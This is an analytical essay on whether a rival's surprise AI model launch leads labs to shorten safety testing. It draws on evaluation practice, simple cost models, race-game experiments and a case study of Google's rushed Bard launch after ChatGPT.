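# Do surprise AI model launches shorten rivals' safety testing?

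## What counts as a surprise launch, and what testing could it shorten?

The claim is that when one AI company unexpectedly releases a strong new model, a competitor tests its own next model for less time than it otherwise would have. Here, "labs" means developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, a lab does safety testing to find out what harm the model could do, for example by helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards against such uses work. Labs mostly set their own timetables for this testing, so they can shorten it when a rival gets ahead. "Racing" means giving up safety work for speed because a rival has gotten ahead.

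### Two kinds of surprise

A launch can surprise rivals by its date or by the model's capability. If lab A shows a new model to selected customers for months and then releases it to the public without notice, lab B knows what is coming but doesn't know when. If lab A announces the date a month ahead, the model may still do far more than anyone at lab B had guessed. A newcomer that nobody was watching can surprise rivals in both ways.

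If only the timing of a rival's launch surprises lab B, B's own nearly finished model is still as good as B thought, and the obvious response is to release it sooner. But if the rival's model is more capable than B expected, B's model may look second-rate. B may then prefer to train it further, which delays the release and means testers must start again on a new version.

A launch counts as a surprise here only if lab B, the rival whose testing might be shortened, did not expect it. Lab B's executives may already know about a launch that surprises the public, because they hear things from investors, customers and former colleagues.

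### From near-final model to release

During training, a lab saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. The final round of testing starts when testers receive a checkpoint close to the one the public will use, and they have usually seen earlier ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework: "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise places tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) at the stage when only the company's own staff use the model. A short final round can therefore follow a good deal of earlier testing.

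Automated capability tests are the quickest part of safety testing. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks and a program marks the answers. A joint report by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes such tests on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American institute gave the model 40 hacking challenges, ten times each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The 400 attempts are independent, so running them on more computers finishes them sooner. But security specialists from three US agencies also read transcripts of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were, and adding computers doesn't speed up that work.

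Experts also test the model directly. In red-teaming, they try to make it behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from expert probing, where specialists judge how useful the model would be to someone with bad intentions. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The panel tried its own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert.

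Safeguard tests check whether the public model's refusals, filters and monitoring will stop people from misusing it. These tests require the safeguards to be in place, and often they aren't at the time of testing. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested didn't have all the safeguards planned for release.

Outside evaluators may do any of this, or they may review the lab's methods instead. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, it ran large experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the experiments.

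Then, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published safety rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) The lab normally also publishes a system card describing its test results and safeguards.

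Much of this work can happen in parallel. One team can run biology tests while another runs hacking tests, outside evaluators can work in the same weeks as the lab's own staff, and someone can draft the system card throughout. The cycle of testing, repairing and retesting is harder to shorten. For o1, the institutes first ran a trial on a small set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults that were holding the model back. They adjusted their prompts and software and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they made more repairs and ran the full set again before writing their report. Extra staff can't make these steps simultaneous, because a team has to do a run before it can repair the faults in it. A lab in a hurry can, however, skip the second full run.

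Test results can also add steps to the schedule. In 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that its Astra model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company ran further evaluations and concluded that the model did reach that level, so it required stronger safeguards.

### Three times that reports confuse

When a news story gives the length of a model's safety testing, the figure may refer to any of three periods. The testing window runs from the start of safety testing on a near-final model to its release. The external access window is the time before release when outside evaluators can use the model. The third period is the time the people responsible have to review the results before the model is released.

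In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish that last interval, the team's time with the results. They regard a few hours or days as a sign of hurry, and say that this has happened in past releases. Their sample answer uses invented dates. The tests end on 23 December, the safety team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model is released to the public on 25 January. If we add that testing began on 1 December and that outsiders had the model for one week of that month, the testing window is about eight weeks, the external access window is one week, and the team's time with the results is two weeks. A journalist who compared this model's eight-week testing window with its successor's one-week external access window would report a collapse in testing, even if the lab had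 treated both models identically.

One reason to spend two weeks on a set of scores is that a score can mislead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question and reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1, apparently no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder format it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct choice, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. Haste probably didn't cause OpenAI's choice of format, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report. Still, it takes time to notice that two models may have scored the same because the test was easy.

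Another complication is that the lab controls the external access window. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. A lab may hand its model over late while its own staff test for as long as ever, or it may give outsiders their full week and shorten its own testing. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that brings four outside organisations into a secure environment on its premises. If such access becomes continuous, the window would be harder to date because there would be no handover to count from. So far the access is limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level"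 access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What evaluators can do in a week, three weeks or longer

Whether a shorter window matters depends on what evaluators would have done with the missing days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can do basic prompting and red-teaming, and use public benchmarks and tools they already own. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software that lets the model show its full ability, or re-run failed tests. As a result, they can miss a dangerous capability because their tests didn't elicit it.

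Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes get less than a week, but they don't separately describe what testing is possible in that time. Judging by the procedure used on o1, a team with a few days could run its ready-made tests and perhaps repair the worst faults, but would then have to report the results of its first full run without time to repeat it.

With 20 business days or more, the same team can write tests for this particular model, debug them and repeat them often enough to separate a real result from chance. The EU's code of practice treats that length of time as appropriate for most evaluations.

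Charnock and colleagues note that giving evaluators longer access takes up the lab's staff and may delay the release. The lab may also keep changing the model, so that after 20 business days the evaluators have thoroughly examined a version too different from the one the public gets. McCaslin and colleagues add that earlier versions are often less capable than the final one, so testing them can underestimate the released model's risks. A week with the final model may be worth more than a month with an early checkpoint, at least for finding out whether the finished safeguards work.

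Deeper access can make up for some lost time. If evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer samples for a reliable estimate. More information from the lab helps them interpret results sooner, if they have time to read it. Charnock and colleagues don't consider these full substitutes for time, since evaluators generally need more time to use deeper access.

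These claims rest on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment comparing what teams miss with a week's access to a model and with a month's. It is reasonable to believe that shorter access makes evaluations worse, but the effect of each lost week is unknown.

### What else lab B might do

A lab may shorten testing in response to a rival's launch, but several other responses look much the same from outside. Lab B may have a model that passed its tests a month ago and that it was holding for a marketing date. If B releases it the morning after Lab A's launch, the release looks rushed even though testing wasn't shortened. B may instead release the model with fewer features, such as without web browsing or the ability to run code. B then has less to test before launch and can test the rest as thoroughly as before.

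A late system card is harder to interpret. The developer may have finished the tests before launch but still been writing the card, or staff may still have been testing when the model was released. Telling which happened requires the dates of the tests.

Lab B can also put more people on the work. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare long and short access, so more days always mean more expert hours. With twice the staff, Lab B can do more work in three weeks than it would have done in five, although the extra people can't shorten the cycle of repairing and re-testing by much.

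Finally, B may delay its release, either to improve a model that now looks weak or because its tests went badly. Labs hold models back even under commercial pressure. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What would show that testing really got shorter

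The best evidence would be a comparison of lab B's dated test plan from before A's launch with a record of the testing B then did. The record would need to show which tests B dropped, shortened or did not repeat, because the number of days spent testing doesn't show whether B added staff or skipped work. Messages or testimony citing A's launch as the reason would connect it to those changes. Without them, a release by B a week after A's shows only that the releases were close together.

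Even then, B's testing time should be compared with what it would have been without A's launch, and the previous model is a poor guide to that. If B tested its last model for six weeks, planned four for the next, a modest update, and took three after A's launch, testing fell by three weeks but the launch accounts for only one of them. Testing windows often shrink for ordinary reasons. AI News, summarising OpenAI's 2025 framework, reported that the company was expanding its automated evaluations because updates had become more frequent and relied less on major new training runs. If B had instead planned eight weeks for a much more powerful model and took seven, its testing would have grown by a week even though A's launch shortened it.

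Release dates also change for reasons unrelated to rivals. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, attributed the request to concern about cybersecurity. If a competitor had launched something that week, an observer who knew only the dates could easily have attributed the change to that launch.

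There is also no unaffected lab to serve as a control, because every lab learns of A's launch on the same day. Comparing labs by how close they were to their own releases would partly address this. A lab already testing a near-final model could rush that testing, while a lab midway through a long training run would have little to rush. If the first lab tested less than planned and the second tested as planned, A's launch would be a more credible cause. The comparison would require internal plans from both labs.

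## Why would a rival's launch change how long a lab tests?

A lab that keeps testing a finished model loses revenue, but it finds faults that could otherwise lead to lawsuits, fines or lost trust after release. A simple model of this trade-off shows which effects of a rival's launch would shorten testing and which would not affect it.

### The cost of another week

Suppose lab B has a near-final model and must choose T, the number of weeks to test it before release. Each week of delay costs B an amount c, mostly in sales. H is the loss B would expect if it released the model with no testing at all. Testing lets B find and fix problems, so after T weeks the expected loss has fallen to H·exp(−kT), where the constant k measures how fast testing works. At k = 0.5 a week, each week removes about 39% of whatever harm remains. B wants to make the sum of the two costs as small as possible:

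total cost = cT + H·exp(−kT)

An extra week adds c to the first term. It also lowers the second term, at a rate of kH·exp(−kT) a week, and this benefit shrinks as testing goes on because there is less harm left to remove. B should test until the benefit has fallen to the level of the cost:

kH·exp(−kT) = c

Dividing both sides by kH and taking logarithms gives the best testing time:

T = ln(kH/c) / k

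If c is greater than kH, testing costs more than it saves from the first day, and the best T is zero.

This example uses k = 0.5 a week and H = $400 million. These numbers and the three values of c in the table are invented.

| Cost of a week's delay (c) | Best testing time (T) | Expected harm left at release |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 6.0 weeks | $20 million |
| $20 million | about 4.6 weeks | $40 million |
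| $100 million | about 1.4 weeks | $200 million |

Each doubling of c shortens the best testing time by about 1.4 weeks, whether c rises from $10 million to $20 million or from $50 million to $100 million. One doubling would therefore cut a six-week testing plan to about 4.6 weeks and a two-week plan to about 0.6 weeks.

Software engineers have long used a similar calculation. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out a model by Goel and Okumoto in which testers can expect to have found a(1 − exp(−bt)) faults by time t, where a is the total number of faults and b is the speed of testing. That leaves a·exp(−bt) faults still to be found, which is the same curve as the one for harm. Goel and Okumoto then weigh the cost of more testing against the extra cost of fixing faults after release. As *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal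 Modular Software Testing* (2009) explains, a penalty for late delivery can go into the cost of testing time, and if testing or delay is expensive enough, the best policy is not to test at all.

The smooth curve fits AI safety testing less well than it fits ordinary debugging. Goel and Okumoto assume that developers start removing each fault as soon as it appears, but a lab that learns its model can help someone make a pathogen may have no quick fix. The curve also implies that the first week of testing is the most valuable. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators with short access often find only obvious vulnerabilities, which suggests that later weeks may matter more.

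Testing also comes in blocks that a lab must either run in full or skip. Suppose a study takes four weeks, gives no useful result until it ends, and would reduce expected harm by $60 million. If the weekly cost of delay, c, is $10 million, the study costs B $40 million, so B runs it. B still runs it if c rises to $14 million, because the total is $56 million. At $20 million a week, the total is $80 million and B skips the study. A small rise in c might therefore change nothing, while a slightly larger one removes four weeks of testing.

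### What a launch changes

Suppose lab A's surprise launch wins over customers worth $300 million to B, and they sign contracts long enough that B can't win them back. B loses that money whether it releases tomorrow or in six weeks, so the loss doesn't change the comparison between c and the benefit of another week of testing. The best testing time is still 6.0 weeks. Economists call such a loss a sunk cost, though executives may still rush a release out of alarm.

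Suppose instead that customers leave gradually until B offers something comparable, and that this costs B an extra $10 million a week. Then c rises from $10 million to $20 million, and the best testing time falls to 4.6 weeks. If H and k stay the same, a rival's launch shortens testing only if it raises the cost of each further week of delay. The launch could also lower that cost. If the customers most willing to switch all left on the first day, those who remain may be loyal enough to wait, so B would lose less per week of delay than before the launch.

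The effect also depends on how far B has got with its tests. If B is three weeks into a six-week plan when c doubles, it should test for another 1.6 weeks, making 4.6 in total. If c jumps to $100 million, the best total is 1.4 weeks, which B has already passed, so it should release at once and skip the remaining three weeks of tests. A lab in its last week of testing can cut only that week, however much the launch hurts it. If a lab won't begin its final tests for six months, A's launch affects their length only if the cost of delay is still high by then.

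A launch can also change H. Suppose people use A's new model to break into hospital networks within days of its release, and regulators promise to closely examine the next model any lab releases. B now has more to lose from a public failure. If H doubles to $800 million while c stays at $10 million, the best testing time rises from 6.0 to 7.4 weeks. If H and c both double, the two effects cancel and B tests for six weeks as planned, even though it is under much more commercial pressure.

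H can also fall. If A's model already gives attackers as much help as B's would, B may expect less blame for releasing its own. Halving H shortens testing by as much as doubling c, so an outsider who saw B release early couldn't tell whether H had fallen or c had risen, and the two would call for different remedies.

B may also increase k, the speed of testing, by moving staff from other projects. With c at $10 million, doubling k to 1 a week cuts the best testing time to 3.7 weeks but also halves the expected harm at release, to $10 million. However, doubling k would take more than doubling the staff because of the cycle of repairs and retests.

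*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a different decision, which is how long a lab should let defenders, such as companies that patch software, use a new model before attackers can get it. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost of delay for every week it withholds the model from attackers. As that cost rises, the best waiting period shrinks in steps, while a larger jump in the model's abilities lengthens it. This is the same trade-off as between c and H. Landolt and colleagues had to try a range of values for the cost of delay, because it varies by lab and release and outsiders can't observe it directly. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a launch raised c at a particular company.

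### Harm that falls on other people

H includes only the harm that the lab itself bears. Suppose that releasing the untested model would cost society $2 billion in total, of which B expects to pay $400 million. With H set to $2 billion and c at $10 million, the formula gives a best testing time for society of 9.2 weeks. B's own best time is 6.0 weeks, so it would stop 3.2 weeks too early for society even if it had no rivals.

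A rival's launch can widen this gap. When a customer moves from B to A, B loses revenue, but A gains it and the customer still has a model to use. B's weekly cost of delay may therefore double, while the cost to society of waiting for B's model stays the same or falls. If so, B cuts its testing to 4.6 weeks. The best testing time for society is still at least 9.2 weeks, so the shortfall grows from 3.2 weeks to at least 4.6.

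Liability could close part of the gap by making B pay for more of the harm it causes, which raises H. It would do less about a disaster that ruins everyone. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, pushing the technology further risks permanently ending all firms' profits.

### Getting out first and catching up

A lab may hurry to release before a rival (pre-emption) or because a rival has already released (catch-up). If lab B is competing with lab A, each week B waits before A's launch is another week in which A might release first. Once A has launched, B can no longer be first, so its pre-emptive reason to hurry disappears.

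Suppose a week's delay ordinarily costs B $10 million, being first would be worth another $100 million, and B thinks A has a 10% chance of launching in any given week. Waiting a week then costs B about $20 million on average, and B plans 4.6 weeks of testing. Once A launches, B has lost the $100 million however long it tests. If nothing else changes, the cost of waiting falls back to $10 million a week and B should test for 6.0 weeks, longer than it had planned. A's launch shortens B's testing in this example only if lacking a competing product costs B more than an extra $10 million a week. If it costs an extra $30 million, waiting costs $40 million a week and the best testing time is 3.2 weeks.

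If B didn't know A was about to launch, it felt no pressure to launch first and planned the full 6.0 weeks of testing. The same extra $30 million a week then cuts its testing by 2.8 weeks, to 3.2 weeks. A lab that had been trying to beat A also ends up testing for 3.2 weeks, but it cuts only 1.4 weeks because it had already shortened its plan. Comparing testing before and after a launch would therefore leave out whatever a lab had cut in anticipation.

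*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) sets out the classic model of pre-emption. Two firms can each adopt a new technology, and both would do better to wait, but whichever adopts first earns more until the other follows. Suppose that in week 20 being first is worth $100 million and being second is worth $40 million. A firm that expects its rival to move in week 20 gains by moving in week 19, so the rival prefers week 18, and the date keeps getting earlier. This stops when moving early costs so much that being first is also worth only $40 million. If the advantage of being first is small enough to begin with, however, both firms can wait and adopt late, which is better for both.

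In the racing version of this model, once the first firm has moved, the second waits for the date that suits it. If AI labs behaved this way, the damage to testing would come before the first launch, and a surprise launch would relieve the pressure on everyone else. But the result that pre-emption uses up the whole advantage of moving first holds for two firms and, as Fudenberg and Tirole show, doesn't generally extend to more than two. With several labs in the market, lab B may lose first place to lab A and still want to launch before lab C.

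*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a choice that looks more like safety testing. Researchers have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop an idea before publishing it. If the first to publish gets all the credit, a researcher should wait as long as another week improves the work by a larger percentage than the chance of being beaten that week. For example, if a rival has a 3% chance of publishing each week, the researcher should wait while the work improves by 5% a week and publish once the improvement drops below 3%. A researcher who fears more competition therefore publishes less mature work. If the rival does publish first, the researcher no longer has a reason to hurry, because all the credit is gone.

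In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) build on that model but let the second to publish keep part of the credit. They also asked 309 structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. Their planned time was about a third shorter, but their score for six kinds of checking, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. These were intentions, and people may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

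The loss of quality appears larger in the biologists' real work. In a public archive of protein structures, the projects with the most scientific promise attracted the most competition. Teams finished them more than two months sooner than the least promising projects, and their measured quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The drop in quality was smaller among publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first, which suggests that competition caused part of it. Harder proteins might also explain some of it. Hill and Stein give good evidence that fear of being beaten makes people hurry, but they don't show what people do after a rival has published, which is closer to lab B's position after a surprise launch.

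*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that acute fear of pre-emption leads developers to bypass their safeguards. Its example is labs that shut down their safety teams, though a lab might also do that to save money or after an internal dispute.

Whether a lab that is behind hurries to catch up depends on what it can still win. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions in which even a tiny head start deters rivals from competing. Much depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. If B's model is better than A's, B can win customers back by releasing it, so it loses business each week it waits. If A's model is clearly better, B may gain very little from an early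 release, and A's launch may hardly change how much B loses by waiting.

### A race game with real players

A lab might not calculate its best testing time. In evolutionary models of AI races, such as the one Han and three colleagues published in 2020, developers follow simple rules and copy those that earn more. In these models, the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it makes harm more likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race.

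Players recruited online raced in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe, they earned 1 unit each; if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each; if they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

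A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk, and a setback harmed only the winner.

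These rules reward getting slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that move adds only a 10% risk. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose safe moves more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Instead, players in both groups chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time, and their choice of gambles did not predict unsafe play. After seeing how these groups behaved, the researchers added a group with a 10% maximum. Its players chose unsafe moves more often, about 64% of the time, so players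 did respond to risk when the difference was large.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, all from the second round onwards. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are more likely to be flukes than a confirmed prediction would be. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move just after their opponent made one. For players who had played safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had played unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.61). That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

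That estimate depends on the method. The researchers also ran a preregistered model that allows some pairs to play unsafe more often than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of only 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. Part of the apparent reaction may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The analysis can't settle this because the researchers didn't assign opponents' moves at random.

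The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.3 times higher for each step a player was behind (p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, however, those further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations also linked being ahead to slightly more unsafe play.

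Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four rules: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent, or start unsafe and then copy. Always playing unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%. The model shows how copying can keep unsafe play going. But it matches the players' behaviour best when success has little influence on which rules spread and players often switch at random, so it describes careful strategists less well.

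The experiment can't show how much competition reduces safety, because every player had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. The players' decisions were also very different from a company's. The whole session took about 20 minutes, and the bonus was at most £5. At a lab, safety staff, lawyers and directors may all influence a release, and a mistake can hurt people who did not choose to take the risk.

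Players could also see each other's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat how much rivals know about each other as something that varies. When A launches a model, B learns that A was ready to release it but may not know how long A tested it, so B can't respond to an unsafe move as directly as the players could. Nobody won the game until the last round, so players were reacting to an opponent they could still beat to the prize, but after a surprise launch B has already lost the chance to be first.

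## Did ChatGPT shorten Google's safety reviews?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Google had already built comparable chatbots but kept them from the public, partly on safety grounds. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users, although two of its reviewers had recommended against it. Because Google already knew how to build a chatbot, its change of course probably reflects a new willingness to take risks. It is harder to establish whether Google also tested less.

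### The chatbots Google held back

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business, reports that Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and that its makers wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until that year, said Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team then gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had caused controversy inside Google by concluding that LaMDA was sentient, the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it.

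Google also had commercial reasons for caution. A chatbot gives one answer, which leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. Employees gave these reasons in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until 2020, told the Post that the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. In the testing model's terms, delay did Google little harm (a low c), and a public failure would have done it a lot (a high H).

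Google may have been planning some kind of release anyway. From August 2022 consumers could use a limited version of LaMDA through the AI Test Kitchen app, and Lemoine told the Post that Google had planned a full release by the end of the year. Google had fired him in 2022, so he may not have known its latest plans. If he was right, ChatGPT changed the terms of a release Google had already planned, but may not have changed its date by much.

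### From ChatGPT to Bard

ChatGPT's launch surprised Google mostly by showing how many people wanted a chatbot with known faults. Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew the quality of its staff, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023) that the company was surprised by how well users received ChatGPT. Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, reports that Fox, a Google executive, found ChatGPT slow and inaccurate and was surprised that people embraced it anyway. OpenAI, which had its own competitive reasons for rushing ChatGPT out, didn't foresee its popularity either. Its president, Greg Brockman, had predicted at most one thread of tweets with 5,000 likes, according to a New York Times passage on the blog New Savanna (2023).

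Within nine days, Pichai had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how this affected employees who dealt with safety. Four employees of Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for a meeting where executives would discuss the safety of Google's products. They had finished their slides when, on a Friday afternoon in December, Walker told them that the agenda had changed and that they would need new slides within days.

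The executives belonged to the Advanced Technology Review Council, which met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Jen Gennai, who attended, ran the Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against Google's AI principles. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had called AI the company's priority, asked the executives to voice their concerns and get in line, and told them to fast-track AI projects. She said that some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. These details come from Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a copy of an April 2023 Times article.

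That same month, Google's executives gave the wider staff a more cautious message. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told a company meeting that wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, and that Google was therefore moving more conservatively. On 21 December, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red", which the reporters compared to pulling a fire alarm. Pichai later denied on Hard Fork that he had issued one, though he agreed that he was gathering the company's resources to respond to the moment. The accounts differ over the label, but nobody disputes that Google's priorities changed.

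The most direct evidence about the speed of reviews is a slide presentation that the New York Times described in January 2023, in an article republished by Khaleej Times. According to the slides, Google had set up a "fast-track review process" called the "Green Lane" initiative, to push the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. Teams developing AI would also find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release. The Washington Post, summarising the same report, wrote that Google had "proposed" a green lane, which would make it less certain that anyone used it. The slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the planned demonstration of a search chatbot, while for other products Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output but not prevent it entirely.

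Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Pichai wrote in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* that the company was opening Bard to "trusted testers" first and would combine their feedback with internal testing. The initial version ran on a small model from the LaMDA family.

One of the first advertisements for Bard included its false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had done years earlier. *"Intense" Google All-Hands Meeting* puts the resulting fall in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 9%. This was a marketing error that anyone preparing the advertisement could have caught by looking up the claim, and it doesn't show how long Google tested Bard for dangerous behaviour.

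Bard opened to some users on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release and 43 days after the trusted testers got access. Those six weeks are longer than the one to three weeks that outside evaluators often get now. But Google chose the testers, and using a chatbot as an ordinary user would is different from probing it for dangerous capabilities.

### The risk review of Bard

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation from April 2023, gives the fullest account of what Google's staff found. It draws on internal documents and what 18 current and former employees said. Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before its launch. One called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". When one employee asked Bard how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. Another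 got answers about scuba diving that could have killed someone. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

Many of these messages are complaints about a poor product, but the advice on flying and diving is a safety matter because a user could die by following it. Employees found both kinds of problem by testing Bard, so their messages are evidence that Google tested it and launched it with known faults.

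Google had begun lowering its standards in December. Employees told Bloomberg that the leadership thought the public would forgive the shortcomings of new products if Google called them "experiments". Also in December, Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scores a product's readiness in several categories, and for some of them, such as child safety, it still required 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not have to reach 99% and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

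Lowering the pass mark can save a lot of time even if no test is cancelled. Suppose a product scores 80%, and each week of repairs and retests removes 39% of the remaining shortfall, as in the earlier example. It would take about six weeks to reach 99% but only four days to reach 85%, and with a pass mark of 80% it could be released immediately. The 39% rate is invented, and Gennai's remark doesn't establish that 99% had been the rule before. She was also describing what might be acceptable, not announcing a policy. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a May 2023 Washington Post article that draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees, gives some support for a lower standard. It reports that Google lowered the bar for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups and developed new measures in areas like fairness.

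In March two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. Two people told the New York Times that the reviewers believed Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch. The same two people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said Gennai overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails, further training and disclaimers. Google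 told the Times that it had kept the launch limited because of these debates. Pichai similarly said on Hard Fork that Google had deliberately started with one of its smaller models because it didn't want to release a more capable one before it was sure it could handle it. He also said that an upgrade to a more capable model was coming "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the interview came out, which was ten days after the launch.

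Both sides agree that the reviewers identified serious risks and that their document changed before the leaders saw it. They disagree on whether the changes weakened it. But if reviewers could not recommend against launching an experiment, as Gennai's defence implies, then calling Bard an experiment removed one of the points at which someone could have stopped the launch.

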